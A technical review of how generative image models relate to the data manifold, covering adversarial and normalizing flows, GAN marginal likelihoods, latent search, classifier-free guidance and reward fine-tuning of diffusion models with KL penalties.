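Zhai and colleagues trained TarFlow by maximum likelihood, without a discriminator. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it reached 2.99 bits per dimension, against 3.69 for Flow++, the best earlier coupling flow in the comparison. A version trained for picture quality had an FID of 2.66, better than BigGAN's 4.06 but worse than a leading diffusion model's 1.55. Likelihood and FID improved together during training. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the patch-by-patch design with coupling layers in an otherwise similar network, the FID without guidance rose from 25.3 to 50.3.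 So coupling layers, rather than the objective, probably caused part of the poor picture quality that Grover and colleagues found under maximum likelihood.

The likelihood record and the best pictures still came from differently trained models. TarFlow's sampling broke down numerically when it was trained with the usual narrow noise on the images. Zhai and colleagues suspect that mapping such a thin distribution to a Gaussian makes the transformation ill-conditioned, with singular values that differ enormously. They obtained good pictures by adding much wider Gaussian noise during training and removing it from the finished samples. A perfect flow must be as thin as its data in every direction, so small singular values aren't necessarily a fault. The adversarial flows went wrong because they were thinner than their data.

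Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 3.8 billion parameters in *STARFlow*. Their flow models the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels, and also trains by maximum likelihood. They use a GAN loss only to fine-tune the decoder that turns codes into pictures, so the flow itself never trains against a discriminator. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still describes TarFlow as the leading flow architecture for sample quality and scale. No published experiment seems to have trained such a flow adversarially and repeated the 2017 measurements, so it is unknown whether a more flexible flow would collapse in the same way.

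The newer "adversarial flow" methods mostly differ from the 2017 flows. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity at which a point should move from noise to an image, usually with a squared-error loss. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that loss with a learned discriminator to train existing models further. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, one model's FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance and from 2.06 to 1.53 with it. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator adversarially to turn noise into an image in one step, and reaches an FID of 1.94 with its deepest network. *FAIL* (2026), which also trains flow-matching models against a discriminator, still lists mode collapse among the usual problems. The improvements in FID make a large departure from the data unlikely, at least in the features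 that FID compares. But FID combines the effects of stray samples and missing images in one number, and a collapse as thin as the one in the 2017 flows would hardly affect it.

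## How does marginalising over latent variables change the answer?

Most GANs have far fewer latent variables than pixel values, and Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a network cannot give its output more dimensions than its input. The images from such a GAN therefore lie on a surface of zero volume in pixel space. Probability per unit of volume is infinite on the surface and zero everywhere else, so the GAN has no direct counterpart to the exact likelihoods that Danihelka and colleagues computed for their flows. One can still define a useful density, either by measuring probability per unit of area on the surface or by adding noise to the images so that they fill all of pixel space.

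### Density on the surface

Suppose a generator has one latent variable and two pixel values, with G(z) = (3z, 4z). All of its images lie on a straight line. A step of 0.01 in z moves the image by 0.05, so the probability spreads over five times the length and the density per unit of length is p(z)/5. At z = 0 this is 0.40/5, or 0.08. The general formula is

p(x) = p(z)·det(JᵀJ)^(−1/2),

where J is the Jacobian dx/dz. In the example, JᵀJ is 3² + 4² = 25. As *Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder in Latent Generative Models* (2025) explains, √det(JᵀJ) measures how much the generator stretches a tiny patch of latent space. When there are as many latent variables as pixel values, the formula reduces to the one for flows, as *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) notes. It assumes that only one latent vector produces each image. If several do, their contributions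 add up.

*Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) notes that the formula holds only on the surface, and a photograph almost never lies exactly there. *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues, 2021) therefore projects each photograph onto the surface before computing its density. In the example, the point (−0.4, 0.3) lies 0.5 from the line and is projected to (0, 0), so it gets the density there, 0.08. A point 500 units from the line in the same direction gets the same density. Because the density doesn't depend on distance from the surface, the paper adds a separate penalty for that distance during training. It also cautions against comparing likelihoods between models with different surfaces, since each likelihood is relative to the area of its own surface.

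### Adding noise to the generator

The other approach assumes that an image is G(z) plus Gaussian noise of spread σ in every pixel value. Write p(x|z) for the density of image x when the latent vector is z. The marginal likelihood of x is then

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z)·p(z) dz,

an average over all latent vectors of how well each one accounts for x. It is positive for every image, so no image lies outside the support. What remains is a matter of degree, and it depends on σ.

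On the line from the example, the log density at a point 0.5 off the line is 0.5²/(2σ²) nats lower than at the nearest point on it. That is 12.5 nats at σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 nats at σ = 0.5. Changing σ can therefore reverse a ranking even when the generator stays the same. The point (9, 12) lies exactly on the line, but only the unusual latent value z = 3 produces it, so its log density is about 4.5 nats below that of the centre at either noise level. This makes (9, 12) more probable than (−0.4, 0.3) by 8 nats at σ = 0.1, but less probable by 4 nats at σ = 0.5.

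Choosing the noise width σ by maximum likelihood sets it close to the typical distance, per pixel value, between the photographs and the generator's surface. The distance penalty then averages half a nat per pixel value, however far the photographs are from the surface. A generator whose surface is farther from the photographs still gets a lower likelihood, but only because its σ is larger and wider noise has a lower peak density.

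The integral also depends on how much of the generator's output passes near an image. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) illustrates this with a spiral-shaped surface. Of two points equally far from the surface, the one near the middle of the spiral can have a higher marginal likelihood because more of the surface surrounds it. For images, this effect is usually small compared with the effect of distance. A million times more probability nearby adds 13.8 nats to the log marginal likelihood, but moving a CIFAR-10 photograph just 1% further from the surface lowers it by 31 nats if σ matches the typical distance.

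### Annealed importance sampling

The integral has no exact formula when G is a deep network. The simplest estimate draws many latent vectors from p(z) and averages p(x|z), but almost none of the draws will produce anything close to x. For the point (9, 12) with σ = 0.1, only about one draw in 2,800 has z within 0.04 of 3, the range that contributes nearly all of the integral. With 50 latent variables instead of one, such draws are too rare for this estimate to be practical.

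Annealed importance sampling approaches the right latent vectors gradually, through a series of distributions proportional to p(z)·p(x|z)^β. At β = 0 this is just p(z), and at β = 1 it favours the latent vectors that account for x. Intermediate values correspond to wider noise of spread σ/√β, so at β = 0.01 the noise is ten times as wide. One run works as follows:

1. Draw z from p(z) and set a weight w to 1.
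2. Raise β slightly to β′ and multiply w by p(x|z)^(β′ − β).
3. Move z at random in a way that preserves the distribution for β′.
4. Repeat the last two steps until β reaches 1.

The average of w over many runs equals p(x). The logarithm of w tends to be too low, and the probability that it exceeds the true log p(x) by more than b nats is below e^(−b). Running the procedure backwards gives an estimate that tends to be too high, but this needs a latent vector drawn from the distribution at β = 1, which is available only for images the model generated.

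*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to six small networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 16 runs per image and 10,000 values of β. On generated images, the upper and lower estimates differed by 0.6 to 1.5 nats for five networks and by 10 nats for a GAN with 50 latent variables. These gaps are small compared with the differences between the networks. The table lists average log-likelihoods in nats (higher is better) for the GANs and the variational autoencoders (VAEs).

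| Network | Test digits | Training digits | Test digits, by kernel density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 latents | 991 | 1,299 | 351 |
| GAN, 50 latents | 627 | 648 | 300 |
| VAE, 10 latents | 705 | 791 | 409 |
| GAN, 10 latents | 329 | 347 | 260 |

Kernel density estimation, which places a Gaussian around each generated sample, ranked the adversarial flow last in Grover and colleagues' comparison on MNIST. Here, even with a million samples, it underestimated the likelihoods by up to 640 nats and ranked the larger VAE below the smaller one, so its ranking of the flow is poor evidence that the real digits lay far from the flow's output.

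Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between samples from the two GANs, although the models' log-likelihoods differed by almost 300 nats. The larger GAN had not memorised its training digits, which scored only slightly higher than new ones. Its mix of digits was uneven, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers that digit's log-likelihood by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, far less than the 364 nats separating the larger GAN from the larger VAE.

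A better explanation came from drawing latent vectors that fitted a given real digit and generating images from them. The VAEs reproduced almost every digit, while the GANs failed on some, including some from the training set. This is a coverage failure in which the GANs miss particular images of digits rather than whole classes of digit.

Choosing a better variance for the Gaussian noise raised the larger GAN's validation score by 79 nats, which closed only part of the gap. A VAE that could set the noise separately for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, but such a model can raise its score just by learning that border pixels are always close to black. So the scores can rank generators that use the same noise model, but their absolute size has little to do with how natural the samples look.

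### A generator that produces mostly garbage

Marginal likelihood is also a poor detector of samples that leave the data manifold. In *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) took a VAE with ten latent variables and replaced 99% of its latent draws with draws from a Gaussian of ten times the variance. The new latent vectors had a length of about 10 instead of about 3.2, and the decoder turned them into garbage. The remaining 1% still came from the original model, so the log-likelihood of a real digit could fall by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.01 bits per dimension.

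They proposed a measurement that separates the two failures. For each real image, they computed the average distance between the image and the generator's output as a function of how much information the choice of z may carry about the image. With no information, z is an ordinary random draw, so the result is the average distance to random samples. With a lot of information, the result approaches the error of the best reconstruction. A single run of annealed importance sampling gives the whole curve, because each value of β corresponds to one point on it.

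The garbage-producing VAE did almost as well as the original when z carried a lot of information but much worse when it carried little. Among ordinary models trained on MNIST, VAEs with more latent variables reconstructed digits better, but their random samples were further from real digits. Huang and colleagues suspect that much of the latent space in these VAEs maps to garbage. GANs with more latent variables also reconstructed digits better, but their random samples were no further from real digits. This is modest evidence that adversarial training keeps random samples near the data. The distance between images is a crude test of naturalness, though, since blurring a VAE's output brought its random samples closer to the digits by this measure.

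### Do photographs lie on a GAN's surface?

Inversion means searching for the latent vector z whose generated image G(z) is closest to a given image x, by gradient descent on ‖G(z) − x‖. Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used the remaining error to compare GANs. Friedman and Weiss did the same with much stronger generators, including StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.88 on CIFAR-10 and 1.94 on ImageNet. For each image, they started from the closest of about 500 random samples, ran 500 to 750 gradient steps, and repeated the search about four times.

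The search reproduced generated images almost exactly, but its error on training photographs was about ten times larger. When it used StyleGAN-XL to reproduce a photograph of a bird, it produced an image of a realistic but different bird.

A failed search does not prove that a photograph lies off the surface, because gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) warns of this for some of the inversion methods it compares. It obtained nearly perfect reconstructions by adjusting the values in an intermediate layer of the generator, but this kind of search can reach images that no z produces. Friedman and Weiss searched only over z because it defines the generator's distribution. Their success with generated images shows that the search usually works when a good solution exists, but good solutions for photographs may be harder to find.

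They then tested whether distance from the surface can tell kinds of image apart. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons reconstructed many photographs of sports cars with the same error as photographs of birds. It reproduced the background of a car photograph and left out the car. It reproduced plain single-colour images, and some enlarged photographs of house numbers, better than the birds it was trained on. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) had already reported good reconstructions of handwritten characters from alphabets absent from the GAN's training data.

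Friedman and Weiss also classified images by training a generator for each class and choosing the class whose generator's surface was closest to the image. This was usually less accurate than choosing the class of the nearest training image. When they used the distance to detect house numbers and plain colours as outliers, most of the GANs did worse than guessing, even with a distance designed to match human perception.

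All of these tests take an image that the generator did not make and measure how closely the generator can reproduce it. Poor reconstructions of training photographs therefore show coverage failure, not that the generator's own samples lie off the data manifold. The realistic but different birds it produced suggest that its samples don't. The search could often reproduce plain single-colour images, so the bird generator seems able to produce images that are not birds. This is the closest these tests come to evidence of off-manifold output, but the search had no penalty for unusual latent vectors, so it doesn't show that ordinary sampling would produce such images.

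### StyleGAN-XL's likelihood of photographs

A surface can be equally close to two images but have more probability near one of them, so Friedman and Weiss repeated the comparison with marginal likelihoods. They set σ² to the average squared reconstruction error of the training images and used annealed importance sampling with 500 values of β. In bits per dimension, where lower is better, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.27 on CIFAR-10 test images, a version of BigGAN scored 6.68, and a diffusion model scored 2.99. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL scored 7.29 and another diffusion model scored 3.4.

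The noise accounts for most of these scores. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the noise variance σ² was 0.018 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a spread of about 34 of the 256 brightness levels. The peak density of this noise gives 6.43 bits per dimension, so no image could score better at this noise level under any generator. For a photograph at the average distance from the surface, that distance adds 0.72 bits, for a total of 7.15. This leaves only 0.12 of the reported 7.27 bits for everything else, including how probable the latent vectors near the photograph are. The same calculation accounts for 6.56 of the BigGAN's 6.68 bits. Both scores are therefore mostly restatements of the reconstruction error and add little independent evidence that the GANs misallocate probability.

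Less noise would not fix the score, because the photographs are about 34 levels away from their reconstructions. But the comparison with diffusion models, whose likelihoods don't include noise of that size, mainly reflects details that the GAN fails to match pixel by pixel. Friedman and Weiss recommend the noise model only for comparing GANs with one another.

The bird generator also gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of birds. Its likelihoods were highest for images with large flat areas and fell as the contrast within small patches rose. Flat areas are easy to reproduce, so a smooth image from the wrong class can lie closer to the surface than a detailed image from the right one.

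Finally, they tested whether the training images belong to the GAN's typical set. They estimated the entropy from the likelihoods of generated images and found that the average likelihood of the training images fell outside the expected range for every GAN. Images of house numbers were sometimes closer to that range than the training images were. This result depends on whether the generated images included the noise that the model assumes, and the paper describes them only as images generated by the GAN. Without noise, they would lie exactly on the surface and score about 0.72 bits per dimension better than true samples from the noisy model. The training images would then fail the test for that reason alone, since σ was chosen to match their distance from the surface. Even if the noise was included, the test again measures how well the GAN covers the training images.

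### Searching for a latent vector with a high score

Inversion maximises similarity to a photograph, but the same search can maximise a classifier's or discriminator's score instead. The search stays on the generator's surface but can leave the typical set of latent vectors. In 512 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has a length of about 22.6, and more than 99.9% of draws fall between 20 and 25.

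In Huang and colleagues' damaged VAE, latent vectors three times the usual length produced garbage. The starting noise of a diffusion model also acts as a latent vector, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that the likelihood of this noise affects the quality of the generated image.

Adding log p(z) to the score pulls z towards the centre of the Gaussian, which is also far from the typical set. Rescaling z to the typical length of 22.6 after every step keeps it from becoming too short or too long, but the search can still reach very improbable points. If the score is the first coordinate of z, for example, random draws rarely exceed 3, but a search on the shell can reach 22.6 by setting every other coordinate to zero. A random draw has about a 1 in 10^113 chance of scoring that high.

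A KL penalty on the latent distribution gives a firmer guarantee. If an optimiser changes the distribution of z from p to q, the KL divergence between the resulting image distribution and the original one is at most KL(q, p). It can be smaller, because G may map different latent vectors to the same image. But the guarantee is relative to the generator's original output, so it doesn't rule out faults already present there. Discriminator-driven latent sampling, which weights latent vectors by the density ratio, corrects such faults only if its discriminator is accurate.

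A latent search can optimise a distribution over latent vectors instead of a single vector. *Direct Fisher Score Estimation for Likelihood Maximization* (2025) inverts a generator by choosing the centre of a small Gaussian cloud of latent vectors to maximise the marginal likelihood of the target image. It tests this on a GAN that generates 16-by-16-pixel digits. Averaging over the cloud takes into account the surrounding latent vectors as well as the best one, but the method does not limit how far the centre may move from the typical set.

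### Deep generator networks

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched a latent space to find what units in image classifiers respond to. Their generator turned a code of 4,096 numbers, taken from a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, back into an image. It was trained to match the original image and that image's features, and to fool a discriminator. They then adjusted the code by gradient ascent so that the image strongly activated a chosen unit.

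The results looked far more like photographs than images optimised pixel by pixel, but they depended on keeping the codes in their usual range. Nguyen and colleagues penalised long codes and clipped every number in them to the range that real photographs produce, and the clipping improved the images substantially. They also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images. They could not have used the score to choose them, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

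One of their experiments shows that a generator's surface can extend well beyond natural images. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator as before, ascent on the ordinary classes often produced coherent, naturally coloured objects, while ascent on the altered classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurred details. The generator could make all of these images even though it had been trained only to reproduce ordinary photographs. Maximising two units at once produced a songbird with the horns of a gazelle.

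The images also lacked variety. In a follow-up, *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) found that searches from different random codes often ended at nearly the same picture. For cardoons, a thistle-like plant, the picture was usually a close-up of one plant on a green background. These pictures resembled the photographs that activated the cardoon unit most strongly, not a random selection of cardoon photographs. In this case, the search stayed close to natural images but covered only a small part of the class.

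To correct this, they replaced pure ascent with an update that moves the code towards more typical codes, raises the class score, and adds random noise. Moving towards more typical codes requires the slope of log p(h), where h is the code. They estimated it with a network trained to remove noise from codes, because the difference between the network's output and its input is approximately proportional to that slope.

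A separate denoising network for codes barely helped. It worked better to turn the code into an image with the generator, turn that image back into a code with the classifier, and use the difference between the two codes as the first part of the update. This made the samples more realistic and more varied, although the best version used almost no noise. Nguyen and colleagues also found the round trip robust to large disturbances of the code, so the generator could still produce realistic images from some unrealistic codes. They suggest that adversarial training may contribute to this by mapping many different codes to common kinds of image. If so, training a generator against a discriminator can make a later search over its codes less likely to produce unrealistic images.

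Restricting the search to images the generator can produce does not always prevent fooling images. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, searching for images that matched a given caption produced many reasonable results, but also some unrecognisable patterns that still scored highly. These were the same kind of fooling images that evolutionary algorithms had found in pixel space.

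## Do guidance and reward training push current image generators off the manifold?

Nguyen and colleagues improved their latent search by combining two gradients, one towards more typical codes and one towards a higher class score. Diffusion models can combine the same two gradients at every sampling step, and text-to-image systems usually give the prompt far more weight than it would have under probability theory. Developers also fine-tune generators against reward models. In both cases, the scoring function normally stays fixed while the samples change.

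### The guided update

At each noise level, classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separately trained classifier to the diffusion model's own slope for the noisy image x, so the sampler follows

∇log p(x) + w·∇log p(y|x),

where y is the wanted label and w is the guidance strength. The first term is what distinguishes this from plain ascent on a classifier's score. By Bayes' rule, w = 1 gives the direction towards natural images with label y. Larger values make the label more obvious in the picture.

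Classifier-free guidance (CFG) needs no classifier. One network learns to remove noise both with and without the label or prompt, and the difference between its two estimates, ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x), replaces the classifier's gradient. The sampler then follows

(1 − w)·∇log p(x) + w·∇log p(x|y).

*CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives 5 to 30 as the usual range of the guidance scale w for text-to-image models. At w = 7.5, the sampler adds 7.5 times the prompted estimate and subtracts 6.5 times the unprompted one, which also magnifies any error the two estimates do not share.

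### Why strong guidance overshoots

The reweighted density p(x)·p(y|x)^w stays within the model's support. To sample from it, a diffusion sampler needs its slope after noise is added, which means reweighting the clean images and then adding noise. Guidance adds the noise first and reweights the noisy images. This gives a different slope unless w is 0 or 1, so the guided update generally does not target the reweighted density, although it appears to.

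Suppose that the only natural images are a truck at −1 and a dog at 1, equally common. For any positive w, the reweighted distribution for "dog" is the single point 1. Adding noise of variance 1 turns it into N(1,1), whose slope, 1 − x, is zero at the dog. The guided slope is

tanh(x) − x + w·(1 − tanh(x)).

This equals 1 − x at w = 1, but at w = 10 it stays positive until x is about 1.65, so guidance pushes samples well past the dog at x = 1. As the noise shrinks, the guidance term fades for samples on the dog's side, and the model's own slope pulls them back to 1, but only if the model has learned the right slope in the region past the dog.

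*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved that supports with some width behave similarly. It placed two classes on separate, mirror-image intervals of a line. The ideal classifier is certain everywhere on both intervals, so reweighting by any power of its probability changes nothing within a class. Yet almost all strongly guided samples end up near the end of their interval furthest from the other class. They remain on the support, so this is a coverage failure.

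Take two classes distributed as N(1,1) and N(−1,1). When the guidance weight w is large, nearly all guided samples for the first class land beyond √(w − 1). At w = 101 that threshold is 10, and only about one in 10^19 draws from N(1,1) exceeds it. The exact reweighted density peaks near 2.5, so most of the displacement comes from reweighting after noising instead of before, not from the choice of target.

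These results assume a perfectly trained model. Chidambaram and colleagues also showed that samples can leave the support when the estimated slope has any error. Training penalises errors mainly where noisy images are common, so a network can be badly wrong in the far tails and still have a tiny average error. In their construction, strong guidance carries the sample into such a tail, where the faulty slope keeps it until the noise is gone. This shows that such a network can exist, but trained networks may not resemble it. They also did not try to find the smallest w at which their results hold. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) objects that the analysis covers only two classes in one dimension.

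Their ImageNet test used a narrow measure of departure from the data. They guided a diffusion model towards tigers and recorded how far its pixel values strayed outside the range from 0 to 255. At a guidance strength of w = 5, no values fell outside the range, and the pictures looked best. Stronger guidance produced out-of-range values and visual oddities. Such values prove that the raw output has left the data, but an image can also leave the data while staying within the range, as random noise does.

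### Measured fidelity and diversity

Researchers usually separate the two failures with precision and recall. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) defines precision as the share of generated images inside the region that real images occupy, and recall as the share of real images inside the region that generated images occupy. Both regions are measured in the feature space of a trained network, so precision can miss any departure that those features don't capture.

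*Beyond and Free from Diffusion* (2025) computed precision and recall from 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images at a range of guidance strengths w. Under CFG, both declined once w passed a threshold, and the colours became high in contrast. The decline in precision means that the samples moved away from real images, at least in feature space. With the paper's own method, which builds guidance into training, precision kept rising as w increased, so the decline isn't inevitable.

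Guidance reduces diversity at ordinary strengths. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance strength w from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older text-to-image model. Recall fell, as did the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Choosing the starting noise more carefully recovered some of the lost diversity at every strength.

*Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) plotted generated samples for a toy dataset with a known fractal shape. Auto-guidance, which steers away from the estimates of a weaker version of the same model, removed the outliers but also narrowed the spread of samples along the shape. A method based on the curvature of the model's density removed the outliers without narrowing the spread.

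Many evaluations of guidance cannot detect whether images have left the manifold. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found only two that reported a measure sensitive to the manifold. The common check is whether a classifier recognises the target class, but a fooling image also passes this check. FID against all of ImageNet rises both when guidance degrades the images and when it restricts them to birds as intended. The paper therefore adds a second FID against bird photographs alone. If the first rises and the second falls, guidance has worked, and if both rise, it has degraded the images.

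### Guidance that tries to stay near the data

At each step, a common sampler called DDIM estimates the clean image from the noisy one and then adds back slightly less noise than before. CFG uses the guided estimate for both operations. Chung and colleagues' method, CFG++, uses it only for the clean image and adds back the noise that the unprompted model predicts. The clean estimate becomes

(1 − λ)·(unprompted estimate) + λ·(prompted estimate),

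with λ between 0 and 1, so it lies between the two estimates instead of far beyond them.

They argue that this keeps the estimate on the data manifold if the manifold consists of flat pieces. The assumption matters because on a curved surface, a point between two others lies off the surface. At high noise, the estimates are also averages over many possible images, so they are blurry and may not lie on the manifold in the first place.

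To compare the methods, they paired each λ with the w that gave the most similar images, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 10,000 images from captions.

| w for CFG | λ for CFG++ | FID, CFG | FID, CFG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 13.84 | 12.75 |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 15.08 | 14.95 |
| 7.5 | 0.6 | 17.71 | 17.47 |
| 9.0 | 0.8 | 20.01 | 19.34 |
| 12.5 | 1.0 | 21.23 | 20.88 |

CFG++ has a better FID in every row, but by at most 1.09, while moving from the weakest to the strongest guidance worsens either method's FID by more than 7. The two methods matched the captions about equally well. FID combines the two failures into one number, so it can't show which one improved, and the evidence for better hands and lettering comes from looking at the images.

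Chung and colleagues also note that ordinary CFG gives the same result if w varies appropriately from step to step. Their formula implies that the matching w is λ divided by the fraction by which the step lowers the noise-to-signal ratio. For example, a step with λ = 1 that lowers the ratio by 8% is identical to an ordinary CFG step with w = 12.5. Keeping λ below 1 can't by itself explain the improvement, because the same step can be written as a mixture of the two estimates or as a large extrapolation beyond them. A better schedule of guidance strengths explains the improvement just as well.

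Manifold-preserving guided diffusion (MPGD), also from 2024, removes the part of the gradient that leads off the data manifold. As *TAG* (2025) describes it, the method computes the gradient at the estimated clean image and uses an autoencoder to project it onto the manifold's tangent directions. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025), which uses MPGD to steer a generator away from unsafe pictures, restates the method's guarantee that the next noisy sample stays near the set of noisy images for its noise level. This guarantee assumes that the data lie on a flat subspace and that the change to the clean estimate runs along it. Photographs do not lie on a flat subspace, and the guarantee also depends on how well the autoencoder's manifold matches that of the photographs.

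More recent methods vary the constraint. *ManifoldGD* (2026) also splits guidance into tangent and normal parts, but warns that strict projection can over-smooth the result by keeping the sampler out of valid regions. *DiffRGD* (2026) keeps each guided step on the sphere where Gaussian noise concentrates, although a sample can have the right length without being typical. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) defines the manifold as the geometry the model has learned, so the surface it tries to preserve includes the model's faults.

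### Training a generator against a reward

Reward training changes the generator's weights so that its ordinary samples score higher on a reward. The reward may be a model of human preferences or a rule, such as whether an object detector finds four giraffes when the prompt asks for four.

DDPO (2023) treats denoising as a sequence of random choices. It generates images, scores the finished ones, and adjusts the network to make the steps that led to high scores more probable. It needs only the value of the reward. DRaFT, from the same year, passes the gradient of the reward back through the sampling steps into the weights. DRaFT might find the reward's errors sooner, because the gradient can point towards patterns that the generator has never produced. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier paper that proposed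 this as a hypothesis. It adds that DRaFT's developers saw visual patterns specific to each reward and some loss of diversity.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought the DDPO approach to flow-matching models. These normally turn noise into an image without further randomness, so they first replaced the sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every noise level. For each prompt the method generates a group of images and computes

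(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes steps that led to a positive value more probable. The objective also includes a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence from the original generator. Each random step is Gaussian, so its KL divergence is the squared distance between the two models' average next images, divided by twice the variance of the step's noise.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. GenEval uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, the text reward checks the spelling of a requested sign, and PickScore predicts human preference. The team then measured image quality on unrelated prompts using models they had not used as rewards, including DeQA, which predicts quality ratings, and ImageReward, which predicts preference.

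| Training | Trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval: before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval: no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval: KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text: before training | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Text: no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text: KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore: before training | 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| PickScore: no KL penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
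| PickScore: KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval or text raised the reward but lowered the independent scores, which is called reward hacking or reward over-optimisation. With the penalty, the reward rose almost as far and quality barely changed. Training on PickScore didn't lower the quality scores, perhaps because they measure much the same thing as PickScore. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on one style, and different random starts gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues judged this loss of diversity by eye.

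They also report that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Stopping an unpenalised run before its quality falls lowers the reward it reaches. The penalised run took longer, but it reached about the same reward as the full unpenalised run without losing quality.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared runs that each trained the same base model on GenEval for 2,000 steps. It measured diversity as the average distance between the features of images made from one prompt, and used HPSv3, another model of human preference, as an independent check.

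| GenEval training | Trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalty prevented the drop in preference and the loss of diversity, but lowered reward by 0.13 at this number of steps. Judged by eye, the runs without a penalty also produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Flow-GRPO does, made the hacking slightly worse. When all the images in a group score almost the same, this division magnifies tiny and often meaningless differences in reward.

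GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of the images in each batch, choosing those that the reward being optimised ranks much higher than two other reward models do, on the theory that the reward is unreliable for such images. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. Whenever the generator has moved far enough from the reference, GARDO replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator, so the total distance from the original has no fixed limit, unlike under an ordinary KL penalty.

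He and colleagues give a good reason to allow that movement. They trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original generator got the count right 1% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with β = 0.04 and 38% for GARDO. A picture of ten objects is a natural image, even though the original generator almost never produced a correct one. A KL penalty discourages movement away from the original generator's usual outputs, whether or not that movement leads away from natural images.

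### How much the quality scores miss

All of these checks rely on other trained networks, which may miss the same faults as the reward. Hong and colleagues tested such networks on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a visible fault, such as a duplicated limb or an impossible tennis racket. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, DeQA in 51%, and a popular aesthetic score in 42%, so DeQA did no better than chance. The fall in DeQA from 4.07 to 2.77 is still good evidence of damage, but the stable value of 4.01 under the KL penalty doesn't show that the images were free of such faults. GARDO compares its reward with ImageReward and the aesthetic score, so it may also fail to flag some images with these faults.

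They also trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator rather than a diffusion model, on several rewards. An object-detection reward simplified scenes and lowered preference scores, while the preference reward HPS oversaturated colours and lowered the scores for matching the prompt. During HPS training, most metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000, so stopping that run early would have avoided the worst of the damage. Every reward led to distorted or merged objects, as did a combination of HPS and object detection. The evidence for these distortions is visual inspection.

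On a separate benchmark called WISE, however, reward training improved realism. Janus-Pro scored 0.36 before reward training, and 0.41, 0.45 and 0.48 after training on object detection, HPS and a prompt-matching reward respectively. Reward training can apparently make a weak generator more realistic on average while adding new kinds of fault. Hong and colleagues built an extra reward by tuning a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 images with and without faults. Adding it to HPS training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. This extra reward resembles a discriminator trained once and then frozen, so a generator trained on it for longer might learn to exploit its errors too.

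Work from 2026 mostly treats over-optimisation as something to manage. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once and found that a penalty with β = 0.001 reduced reward hacking early in training without lowering any final reward. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), training on GenEval improved a separate measure of how well images match their prompts, while PickScore fell only modestly, late in training. According to the paper, GenEval's detector works best on simple, unambiguous pictures, which people may find less attractive.

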